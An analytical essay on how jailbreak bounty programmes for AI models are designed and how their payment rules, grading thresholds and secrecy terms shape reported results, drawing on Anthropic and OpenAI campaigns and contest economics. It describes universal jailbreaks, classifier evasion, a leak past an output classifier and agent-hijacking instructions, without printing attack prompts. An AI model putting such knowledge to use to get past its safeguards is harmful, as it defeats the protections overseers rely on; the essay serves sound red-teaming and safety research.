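# How bounty design shapes the results of jailbreak red-teaming

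## How a jailbreak bounty programme works and what it reports

A jailbreak bounty programme pays people to get past an AI model's safeguards and tell the developer how they did it. The idea comes from software security, where companies have long run bug bounties, which reward researchers for privately reporting flaws in a product. A bounty programme is one way to organise red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The developer gets a list of weaknesses to fix and a result it can publish, usually as evidence that the model is hard to misuse.

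### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Some of what a large language model learns in training could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards are the measures that keep such content from users. Anthropic lists four in a description of its model Claude Fable 5: training the model to decline, classifiers, access controls, and offline monitoring of use. Bounty programmes mostly test the classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what a user sends and what the model writes, and block the exchange when they detect forbidden material.

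Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but it also blocks more legitimate questions. A robustness figure therefore means little without the refusal rate, since a model that refused everything would never be jailbroken.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains content the developer means to withhold. Many jailbreaks work on only one question or a handful. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on all or nearly all questions in a forbidden domain, so it in effect removes the model's safeguards in that domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also require the strategy to work reliably and produce highly detailed, specific answers.

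Developers care most about universal jailbreaks because the attacker they have in mind has bad intentions and no expertise. That person cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the jailbreak has to work reliably. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak also has to work on most of the questions that come up along the way, and textbook knowledge will not be enough for any of them. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a technique has an independent 60 per cent chance of obtaining a full answer at each. The chance of obtaining all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. Sharma and colleagues built a similar model, taking the 60 per cent from their most successful tester, and they present it only as an illustration. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and a patient attacker can combine several narrow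 jailbreaks.

A more practical reason not to pay for narrow jailbreaks is that nobody knows how to stop them. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones too. A bounty on any jailbreak would constantly pay for results the developer already expects. Breadth is only one part of severity, though. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also scores how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily the technique can be turned into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

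As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both run standing, application-only programmes for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 per find, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward in July from $25,000 to $50,000. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests with prize money from several developers and private ones with vetted testers (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026), though its current $300,000 challenge concerns hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. Many general AI bounties exclude jailbreaks, including Google's (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*) and OpenAI's public safety bounty, which leaves them to periodic private campaigns (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026).

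### From application to published figures

Sharma and colleagues reported Anthropic's first large campaign in January 2025, describing each stage of the process in unusual detail. The testers attacked a prototype set of classifiers protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has since replaced that model many times, and later campaigns changed the safeguards and the rewards.

The campaign began with an open call through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms, and Anthropic received 800 applications. The form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included some open-ended questions. An older Claude model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, six of them recruited by other routes and the rest chosen from the applicants with high scores. Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of the 405 were active, meaning that they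 sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Anthropic then gave accepted testers the access it had promised to a safeguard not yet released to the public, and told them how the system was built. In its present programme, Anthropic gives participants a free version of its latest model with the live classifiers attached. It requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, the classifiers and any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed.

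Testers had to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic worded the questions so that they revealed nothing dangerous. Using a fixed list makes the testers' reports comparable. However, the list also has to represent everything a real attacker might ask, which ten questions may or may not do well. Some of the ten were far harder to get answered than others.

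A tester who thought a technique worked submitted a report with the model's outputs for whichever of the ten questions it had answered, and had to include message identifiers. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic used the identifiers to retrieve the original exchange and grade it again, which guards against invented or edited outputs.

Jailbreak bounties differ most from ordinary bug bounties in how they are graded. A software exploit normally either works or fails, but a jailbroken answer can be vague, partly right, or long and useless. Anthropic therefore compared each answer with those from a version of the model without safety training. It collected that version's answers to each question and used them to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer contains. A language model then counted how many of those points appeared in the tester's output. To succeed, an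 output had to reach at least half the average score of the model without safety training on the same question. For most of the campaign, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, with larger payments for reports that answered more questions. It paid $95,000 over the whole campaign, including almost $3,000 to testers for filling in surveys about their working hours. Other programmes use different formulas, such as a single prize for the first person to succeed.

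Testers submitted 113 reports. HackerOne's staff marked 17 as not applicable, and Anthropic dropped nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that testers had replaced with resubmissions, which left 85 for analysis. No report had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nine had such answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required the unguarded model's full detail. By that standard, no report had answers to more than five questions, and no tester had answers to more than six across all their reports. The abstract lists more than 3,000 hours of effort, the conservative end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720.

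The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The campaign therefore showed that classifiers could withstand this particular search, but with a refusal rate too high for any commercial product. That is a real finding, but a much weaker one than the headline suggests. Anthropic later built a better version with a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent, and when the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against it, fewer got through than before. But the testers had written those prompts to beat the old system, and nobody in the campaign had attacked the new one. Sharma and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be representative.

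### What "no universal jailbreak" depends on

Developers now routinely report how long testers attacked a model without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 in 2026, it said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models and that none had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Readers may naturally take such a statement as a measurement of how much attack the safeguards can withstand.

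It is a measurement of the safeguard and the search together. A developer could leave a model exactly as it is, halve the reward or demand ten answers where six would have done, and end up with a different number of finds. The terms of a campaign can change three things: the amount of effort that testers spend, the direction in which they spend it, and the reporting, meaning which finds testers hand in and which of those the developer counts. A rough formula keeps them apart:

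counted finds ≈ hours of effort × finds per hour × share of finds reported and counted

The strength of the safeguard enters only through the finds per hour, and so does the direction of effort, because people who look in the wrong place find less. If the left-hand side is zero, the formula alone cannot tell a reader which factor on the right was small. (It is only rough. An expert's hour is worth more than a beginner's, and the hundredth hour on a problem is not like the first.)

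Anthropic's $95,000 comes to about $20 an hour when spread over the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, or between $13 and $29 across the range that Sharma and colleagues consider plausible. That is not much for skilled security work. Testers were presumably after the $15,000 rather than an hourly wage, and some will have taken part out of curiosity, so the low rate does not prove that the search was half-hearted, but better-paid people might have kept going for longer. The supply of testers is another limit. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack frontier models now that the work has become more technical.

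A bounty also directs testers' effort, which is easier to overlook and may matter more in the 2025 result. An answer earned its full reward once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers earned nothing more by improving it further. The paper's abstract claims that no tester found a universal jailbreak giving detail *similar* to an unguarded model's across most of the questions, but Anthropic was not paying anyone to meet that standard. Sharma and colleagues list this among their limitations and accept that testers might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The finding that no report answered all ten questions at half detail is better evidence, since each further answer at that level earned more money. Other terms steer testers differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would answer five questions from a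 clean chat without triggering moderation, and only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A sensible tester under those rules would ignore every other product and spend little time on techniques that need more than one prompt.

What gets reported depends on both the testers and the developer. Testers may hold back a partial find in the hope of turning it into a better-paid one, or decide that a small award is not worth the paperwork. The developer decides what counts as a success. Had Anthropic set the threshold at more than six questions out of ten at half detail, the same reports would have yielded nine universal jailbreaks, whereas the paper has none. Sharma and colleagues reasonably reply that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied, because testers had learned to satisfy the grader. If one accepts their reading of the answers, none is closer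 to the truth than nine.

One report from the same campaign is harder to classify. It first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a deployment error had let through up to 128 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the infrastructure and did not count it against the classifiers. They were right to exclude it when measuring whether the classifiers recognise harmful content, but an attacker using the system at the time would still have received the text.

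Disputes of this kind also arise over finished products. In 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that there had been no jailbreak, because some of the outputs had not come from that model and the others held only general information that was already public.

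## Choosing what to pay for

A developer must decide what to pay for before it decides how much to pay. Two programmes can both advertise $25,000 but give the same tester very different chances of receiving it.

### Payment rules and what they reward

Under a first-to-find prize, the developer pays only the first tester or team to meet the condition. This limits what the developer spends and brings in the first report quickly, because a tester who waits may lose the prize. Once somebody has won, the others have no financial reason to continue, so the developer learns that a universal jailbreak exists but little about how many of its testers could have found one.

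With per-report payment, the developer pays for every report it accepts, so testers can worry less about rivals and the developer is more likely to see several routes past the same safeguard. The drawback is that the total has no limit, and a developer that has overestimated its safeguard could owe many times what it budgeted.

Some programmes scale the payment by the number of questions answered, as Anthropic did in its first large campaign. A tester with six answers out of ten then has a reason to submit them, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule the developer might never hear of them. Scaling also weakens the incentive to finish. Suppose a programme pays $2,500 per question, and a tester with six answers sees a 5 per cent chance of getting the other four in 30 more hours. The expected payment for that work is $500, or about $17 an hour. If the programme instead paid $25,000 for all ten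 and nothing for fewer, the expected payment would be about $42 an hour.

A quality multiplier raises the payment for reports that are more useful to the developer. OpenAI has added one to its software security bounty, which is separate from its jailbreak programmes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical flaws in core products earn a base reward of up to $30,000 and exceptional ones up to $100,000, before the multiplier and other bonuses. OpenAI wants reliable proofs of concept (working demonstrations of a flaw) because they help engineers isolate and fix the bug.

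A jailbreak bounty could use a multiplier to reward detail beyond the threshold. Testers in Anthropic's first campaign had no financial reason to supply that detail. But paying for higher scores would give testers even more reason to tailor their submissions to the grader.

With discretionary awards, the developer decides on payment after seeing the finding, so it can reward useful work that the rules did not foresee. But a tester planning the next month's work has to discount these awards for the chance of not being paid. A one-in-five chance of a $5,000 award is worth $1,000 on average, and less to a tester who has heard that the company is stingy.

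Testers paid by the hour can report dead ends and narrow jailbreaks without losing money, and they have no reason to withhold a result. But they earn nothing extra for finding a universal jailbreak, and the developer cannot easily tell how hard they are working. Hourly pay therefore suits employees and contracted specialists, whom the developer can supervise, better than a crowd of strangers.

### What a $25,000 reward is worth

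If a developer pays $25,000 for every successful report, a tester who needs 30 hours for a serious attempt and has a 5 per cent chance of success earns $1,250 per attempt on average, or about $42 an hour.

If ten equally able testers each make such an attempt, and chance decides which of the successful ones gets there first and takes the only prize, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Split equally, that gives each tester about a 4 per cent chance of the money, which makes the attempt worth about $33 an hour. If the safeguard is weaker and each tester has a 50 per cent chance of success, the gap between the chance of succeeding and the chance of being paid is much wider, because somebody will almost certainly succeed but the other nine will receive nothing.

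| Each tester's chance of success | Return with per-report payment of $25,000 | Return with one $25,000 prize among ten testers | Single prize needed to match the per-report return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42 an hour | $33 an hour | about $31,000 |
| 50% | $417 an hour | $83 an hour | about $125,000 |

First-to-find prizes therefore reduce a tester's expected return most when the target is easy. On a hard target, rivals matter little because they will probably fail too. If the safeguard is as strong as the developer believes, the developer loses little by offering a single prize. But it is running the campaign because the safeguard might be weaker than it believes, and in that case a single prize discourages the testers who would have shown how weak it is.

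A single $25,000 prize costs the developer less because it buys less search effort. If the developer sets the prize at the level in the last column, which buys the same search as the other rule, its expected cost is the same under both rules: $12,500 for the hard target and $125,000 for the easy one.

These averages also overstate the offer's appeal. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the usual result is 30 hours of unpaid work, and most people dislike such odds. Suppose the tester has savings of $20,000 and values money on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to her. She would then accept about $28 an hour in guaranteed pay in place of the $42, and about $22 in place of the $33. The difference would be smaller for a wealthier tester, or one who spreads her time over many bounties. A developer that pays only for complete success is therefore likely to lose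 testers who need a steady income before it loses hobbyists.

Duplicate reports push per-report payment back towards paying only the first finder. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) describes the normal rule in ordinary software bounties as one payment per bug, to whoever reports it first. It also cites research by Zrahia and colleagues, who found that on the bounty platform Bugcrowd during the COVID-19 pandemic, the supply of hackers grew faster than the demand for them, duplicate submissions increased, and the expected reward for a valid submission fell.

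Duplicates are less clearly defined for jailbreaks. Two testers may have the same idea but word it differently, and a fix for one version may not stop the other. A developer could pay for both or count them as a single find. Unless the rules settle this in advance, a tester cannot know whether she is being offered $42 an hour or closer to $33.

### When testers submit and when they stop

A first-to-find prize makes testers hurry. They submit the first version that meets the condition and have no reason to spend another week finding out how much further the technique goes. Payment that rises with the number of questions answered can instead make them hold back a partial find, particularly if they fear the developer will fix the weakness as soon as it reads the report.

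Rising rewards are another reason to wait. A tester who expects a reward to double earns more on average by holding her find back, as long as she puts the risk of losing it to a rival or a fix at less than half. OpenAI guarded against this when it increased its security bounties. Pogorelec reports that the company applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and paid the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, so a researcher who had reported a few weeks earlier lost nothing by not waiting.

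Testers must also decide when to give up. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of software bounties, describes how each further bug is harder for an individual researcher to find. If the payment per report stays flat, the hourly return falls with every find, and eventually a new programme elsewhere pays better for the researcher's time. OpenAI's security bounty now has a five-tier loyalty scheme, with larger bonuses at higher tiers, and separate bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features. The loyalty scheme encourages experienced researchers to stay, and the pools direct them to new features, where bugs should be easier to find.

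### What contest theory adds

The prize calculation above is a special case of a formula in a paper on contests in which a crowd looks for one hidden thing. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, imagine an organiser who invites *n* people to search. Each person knows what searching would cost them, but not what it would cost the others. Anyone who searches succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the rest, and the organiser gives a prize *V* to one of the successful searchers at random. If a fraction *F* of those invited choose to search, each searcher's chance of winning is

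(1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ) / (*nF*)

or the chance that anybody succeeds, divided by the expected number of searchers. When everyone takes part, *F* is 1 and the formula gives the 4 per cent and 10 per cent behind the figures in the table.

The fraction *F* varies, however, because people search only if their cost is below the expected prize, which is *V* times the chance of winning. In equilibrium, a larger prize raises this cutoff and makes a find more likely.

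Inviting more people does not always raise the chance of a find. Each extra person might succeed, but also lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which leads some of the others to drop out. In one example by Gersbach and colleagues, anyone who searches is sure to succeed, but nearly everyone's costs are close to the value of the prize. As the number of people invited goes from two to four, the chance of a find falls from 31.1 to 29.2 per cent, before it starts to rise again. They also prove, under a mild condition on costs, that inviting more people cannot lower the chance of a find if the target is hard enough to find. Universal jailbreaks on well-defended models are presumably that hard to find, so their developers should not need to worry much about this effect.

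Another of their results bears more directly on what a campaign without finds can prove. Suppose each searcher has a 50 per cent chance of success, and even the lowest search cost is a quarter of the prize. The chance of a find then never exceeds about 80 per cent, however many people the organiser invites, because most of them see the competition and decide not to search. The limit disappears if some people will search without payment, out of curiosity or to build their reputation. Such enthusiasts may therefore matter more to a bounty than their number suggests, and inviting many testers does not guarantee a thorough search.

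Gersbach and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed sum of prize money. A single prize attracts the most searchers, and equal prizes for every rank attract the fewest, because the first prize is paid whenever anyone succeeds but a second prize is paid only if at least two people do. Organisers may still prefer to split the money, because a single prize can attract more search than the find is worth to them.

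This result concerns a fixed sum, whereas per-report payment adds money whenever another tester succeeds, so the result does not prove that first-to-find is the best rule for jailbreak bounties. It is also not evidence against the second prizes that some jailbreak programmes offer, because those reward a different and easier achievement rather than second place at the same one.

The model also includes hourly pay, represented by an expert who searches regardless of the prize because the organiser covers the cost. If the expert can also win the prize, some of the crowd drop out. A strong enough expert more than makes up for them, but a mediocre one can leave the organiser with a lower chance of a find than with no expert. Developers that run a salaried red team alongside a bounty can avoid much of this problem by barring staff from the prize, although outside testers may still expect staff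 to find and fix the easier weaknesses first.

The model leaves out several features of jailbreak red-teaming. In it, people either search or do not, so they cannot put in ten hours and then decide whether to put in ten more. They either find the object or do not, whereas a jailbreak may work on seven questions out of ten. They also all know the value of *q*, which a jailbreak campaign is meant to determine.

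Gal-Or and colleagues start from different assumptions and let people choose how hard to work. In their model, a software company sets its release date and its bounties, and then expert testers, non-expert testers and malicious hackers all decide how much effort to spend. Effort becomes more expensive the more of it a person puts in. Non-experts cannot find severe flaws at all, and only the first to find a flaw gains anything from it. In the case that the authors consider most realistic, experts ignore minor flaws entirely, and each one's effort on severe flaws is

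effort = *K*(*r* + *p*) / ((*n* + *m*)*c*)

where *K* is the likelihood that a severe flaw remains, *r* is what the find would do for the tester's reputation, *p* is the bounty, *n* and *m* are the numbers of expert testers and malicious hackers, and *c* is a measure of how costly the work is.

Two things follow for jailbreak bounties, if one treats a universal jailbreak as the severe flaw and a narrow one as minor. The relative sizes of the payments sort the testers. Experts concentrate on severe flaws only while the expected return there, after costs, is higher than the return on minor ones, so a programme that pays too well for narrow jailbreaks could draw its best people away from universal ones. And money and reputation add together. A non-disclosure agreement that stops a tester from talking about a find reduces *r*, and the developer would have to raise *p* by the same amount to keep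 the effort where it was. The formula also implies that bounties have a muted effect on people who are partly in it for the reputation. If the two are worth the same to a tester, doubling the bounty increases her effort by only half. (Measured responses in software bounties are weaker still.)

The model is less helpful for predicting whether a campaign will find anything. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that the chances of success of all the experts and malicious hackers add up to one. Somebody is therefore certain to find a severe flaw if there is one, and a bigger bounty only makes it more likely that the finder is an expert rather than a malicious hacker. That may be a tolerable simplification for software that thousands of people attack for years, but in a jailbreak campaign that lasts a few weeks, the main question is whether anyone will find a flaw at all.

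*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes strengthening weak incentives by planting artificial bugs in the system. In a jailbreak campaign, a planted weakness could give testers a realistic chance of payment even when the safeguard is otherwise strong. It might also help interpret a campaign that found no real jailbreaks. If testers also missed a planted weakness of known difficulty, the search was probably too weak to show much about the safeguard. The developer would have to keep the planted weakness out of the public product, and it may be hard to make one that resembles a real jailbreak.

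### Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic used first-to-find prizes in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers attached. To pass each of the eight levels, a participant had to get the model to answer a question on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model.

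The smaller prize rewards persistence, and the developer learns from it how far an attacker can get by combining narrow jailbreaks. Working towards it also helps participants pursue the larger prize, since someone with eight separate jailbreaks can try to generalise each one.

Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, one with what HackerOne calls a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two with several individual jailbreaks. Together they received $55,000. The published terms had provided for two winners and $30,000, so Anthropic paid at least $25,000 more than it had promised. HackerOne does not say how much each team received.

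Once the results were in, Anthropic in effect turned a first-to-find contest into something closer to payment per report. That was generous and may well have encouraged people to enter later programmes, but it can hardly have increased effort in this one, because participants knew only the published terms. The teams that finished after the main prizes had gone must either have kept working for other reasons or not have known they were too late. If they had stopped when the published terms gave them reason to, Anthropic would have learned of fewer successful attacks on the same safeguard.

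The "borderline" category shows that even a condition that sounds exact can require judgement. A prompt that needs small changes from one question to the next could count as one jailbreak or as eight, and $10,000 depended on the answer. The prizes may not be the reason participants found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's earlier private campaign had offered up to $15,000 per report and found none, but it had different participants and questions, and Anthropic revised its classifiers between the two.

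### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started with a very similar pair of prizes and then moved away from it. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed less than two months later. The GPT-5.5 bounty and the standing private programme came in 2026.

| Programme | Main reward | Second prize | Questions | Other conditions |
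|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first team to answer all the questions with several prompts | Ten, on biology and chemistry | One prompt, from a clean chat |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000, on the same terms | Ten, on biology and chemistry | As before, and without triggering moderation |
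| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | None | Five, on biology | As for GPT-5, and only in the desktop version of Codex |
| Standing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | None | Number not announced | GPT-5.6 and later models; GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026 |

All four programmes require an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and allow OpenAI to give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion.

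From GPT-5 onwards, the moderation condition required testers to avoid detection as well as refusal. In the earlier ChatGPT agent programme, a prompt that produced all ten answers would have won even if it had triggered moderation flags. Paying for undetected jailbreaks makes sense if the developer can act on the flags, since an attacker whose account is closed after the second question can't use it to get the remaining answers. But the condition also makes results harder to compare, because a prompt that would have won in July could fail in September against an identical model.

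Dropping the second prize probably mattered more to testers than it appears to. Under the 2025 terms, the first team to get every question answered using separate prompts could expect $10,000. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, it could only hope for a discretionary award of unknown size. OpenAI also halved the number of questions, which should make a universal jailbreak easier to find, so the new terms were not simply worse for testers. They favoured people who thought they could find one strong prompt over those good at taking questions one by one.

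For the standing programme, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and no longer mentions the first finder. It offers the money for "a universal jailbreak" without saying whether every successful tester will receive the full amount. Paying for each find would make sense in a programme with no closing date, because a single prize would leave testers with little incentive once someone had won it. But OpenAI could just as well mean one prize per model.

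Under the worked example's assumptions, this ambiguity can matter more than the doubling. If the safeguard is weak and each of the ten testers has a 50 per cent chance of success, doubling a single prize raises the return from $83 to about $167 an hour, while paying every finder $50,000 raises it to about $833. At a 5 per cent chance, the doubled single prize returns about $67 an hour and paying every finder returns about $83, so the wording matters much less.

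The increase also applied to GPT-5.5, whose testing period had 18 days left. A tester who found a universal jailbreak in May and waited to report it until the announcement on 9 July could have asked for twice as much, provided nobody else had reported one first. OpenAI announced no top-up for earlier finds, though it later gave one to security researchers.

OpenAI has announced terms for these programmes but no results. It did not give the number of testers, the hours they spent or whether anybody had won in any of the four announcements. Testers cannot easily supply this information, because the non-disclosure agreement under both the 2025 and GPT-5.5 terms covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The higher reward fits equally well with nobody having claimed the $25,000 or with somebody having claimed it and OpenAI wanting more finds of the same kind.

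### Small and unpredictable rewards

The sharpest complaint about payment concerns OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March for other kinds of misuse, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek reported that the maximum reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommended fixes, and that OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay and how much.

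*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these terms may be putting researchers off. At the time, OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post gives three possible explanations: OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, too few people know about the programme, or the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Its author thinks the first is the most likely but notes that outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted and rejected, or why.

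Six rewards is not obviously a low number, because the programme had been public for only a few months. The post dates it from July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce it until March 2026, and the post appeared while the GPT-5.5 bounty was still running. The $250 average is stronger evidence, since it is about a thirtieth of the advertised maximum. A researcher who expects a similar payment could justify only an afternoon's work.

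The post also objects to the 50 per cent rule, arguing that a technique that works only occasionally can still do a great deal of harm. An attacker who can try ten times with a technique that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in about 65 per cent of cases, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI reasonably wants reports that its engineers can reproduce, but it could encourage such reports by paying less for unreliable techniques instead of nothing.

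OpenAI does not seem to have answered the complaint directly. The closest it has come is its 2023 explanation for leaving model safety out of its first bug bounty. As quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. This is a reasonable argument for not running a bounty but a poor one for running a bounty with unpredictable rewards, since researchers spend the same time whether or not the developer can fix what they find. The post proposes publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid and the reasons, which would cost little and would let researchers judge what a find is likely to be worth before they start looking.

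## What happens when rewards rise

Economists use elasticities to describe how strongly people respond to pay. A bounty's reward elasticity is the percentage change in discoveries divided by the percentage change in the reward. Doubling the reward brings in 20 per cent more discoveries at an elasticity of 0.2, and twice as many at an elasticity of 1. The best direct evidence comes from software security, where Google more than tripled its top reward in July 2024.

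### Google's increase of July 2024

Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program pays outside researchers who report security flaws in its products. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, Google raised its rewards on 11 July because its systems had become more secure and bugs were taking much longer to find. The maximum for a single flaw rose from $31,337 to $101,010, or $151,515 for an exceptionally good report. Google raised rewards most for Tier 0, the products where a flaw would have global impact, and left them roughly unchanged for the least important products.

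A 2025 study of the programme, later revised, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The data cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers in that programme and 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes that did not raise their rewards. They exclude duplicates and any bugs that came from grants or special events.

The researchers first compared the average number of bugs per month before and after the change. A difference in averages could come from an existing trend, so they also used regression discontinuity. They fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts after, then measured the gap between the lines at the moment of the change. A slow trend would not produce a sudden gap. For the elasticities, they used the average amount Google actually paid per bug, which was usually far below the published maximum.

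The total rose by about 13 bugs a month, or 37 per cent. The discontinuity estimate was also about 13, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are compatible with no immediate jump. That is only weak evidence against an effect, because a researcher who starts looking in July may have nothing to report until the autumn. A more serious problem is that the two programmes with unchanged rewards also received more bugs, an increase of 11 per cent, so more than a quarter of the rise might have happened without higher rewards.

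The elasticity was about 0.2 for all bugs and 0.24 for bugs that Google's reviewers rated as high or critical in severity. It was much higher for "high-merit" bugs, the reviewers' label for reports of exceptional quality. These rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, an elasticity of 1.34 with an interval from 0.36 to 5.39. The first version of the study reported 5.66 a month after the increase and an elasticity of 2.16. The two versions differ by only six bugs over six months, so the estimate is based on very little data.

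Some of the extra high-merit reports may also have been better descriptions of flaws that people would have reported anyway. Under its new terms, Google paid 1.5 times as much for exceptional reports, which gave researchers a reason to spend longer on the write-up.

### The top-tier estimate

The elasticity for Tier 0 bugs was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. Taken literally, it means that a 10 per cent increase in the reward would bring in 72 per cent more bugs. The numbers behind it are less dramatic:

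| Tier 0 | Before the increase | After the increase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per month | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% |
| Average payment per bug | $7,417 | $16,626 | +124% |

The published elasticity of about 7.3 is the 900% rise in bugs found per month divided by the 124% rise in the average payment. But the monthly rates come from small counts, six bugs in the first 18 months (0.33 a month) and 20 in the next six (3.33 a month). With only six bugs in the first period, chance can change the result a lot. If researchers had found three more before Google raised its rewards, at the same average payment, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. If they had found one more and Google had paid the old maximum of $31,337 for it, the average payment would have risen much less, and the elasticity would have been about 14.

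The formula also overstates the elasticity because it measures both changes as percentages of their starting values, and a percentage change from a very small number can be very large. Calculating the elasticity from the logarithms of the same four numbers gives about 2.9, which implies that a 10 per cent increase in the reward would bring in about 31 per cent more bugs.

The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. If the 26 bugs had been equally likely to arrive in any of the 24 months, the chance of 20 or more arriving in the last six would be less than one in ten million. Bugs are not fully independent, since a researcher who finds one flaw often finds related ones, but that would not explain so large an increase. Something made people find more Tier 0 bugs after July 2024, and the higher reward is the obvious candidate.

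### What else changed

Other things changed besides the reward. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products, which had accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the bugs, into a separate programme with similar rewards. The main analysis counts both programmes. Excluding all cloud bugs left 500 bugs, and the rise in the total was no longer significant, although Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still increased. A large grant to a few top researchers in December may have hidden part of the effect by drawing them away from ordinary bug hunting.

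Pay was not constant before July either. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* allow temporary bonuses on chosen products from June 2023 onwards. In April 2024, Google announced that it would raise rewards up to tenfold in some categories of its separate mobile app programme, which may have drawn researchers away from the main programme shortly before the comparison date.

Average payments are also an imperfect measure of what Google was offering, because they can rise when valuable bugs make up a larger share of reports. In the two programmes with unchanged rewards, the average payment per bug still rose by 76 per cent. Google (2025) reported that total payouts in one of them, the programme for abuse of its products, grew by 40 per cent in 2024. In the main programme, the move towards Tier 0 would have raised the average even if the price of each kind of bug had stayed the same. The elasticity of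 0.2 for all bugs therefore probably understates the response to the price increase itself.

In the extended data, which run to September 2025, the total kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones. If so, part of the initial surge came from existing bugs that were easy to find, and a developer could not expect the higher reward to produce the same number every six months.

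### Who responded

The study separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase, which is normal because some people always leave, but they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. Most likely, they had always been able to find such bugs but had not thought them worth the time.

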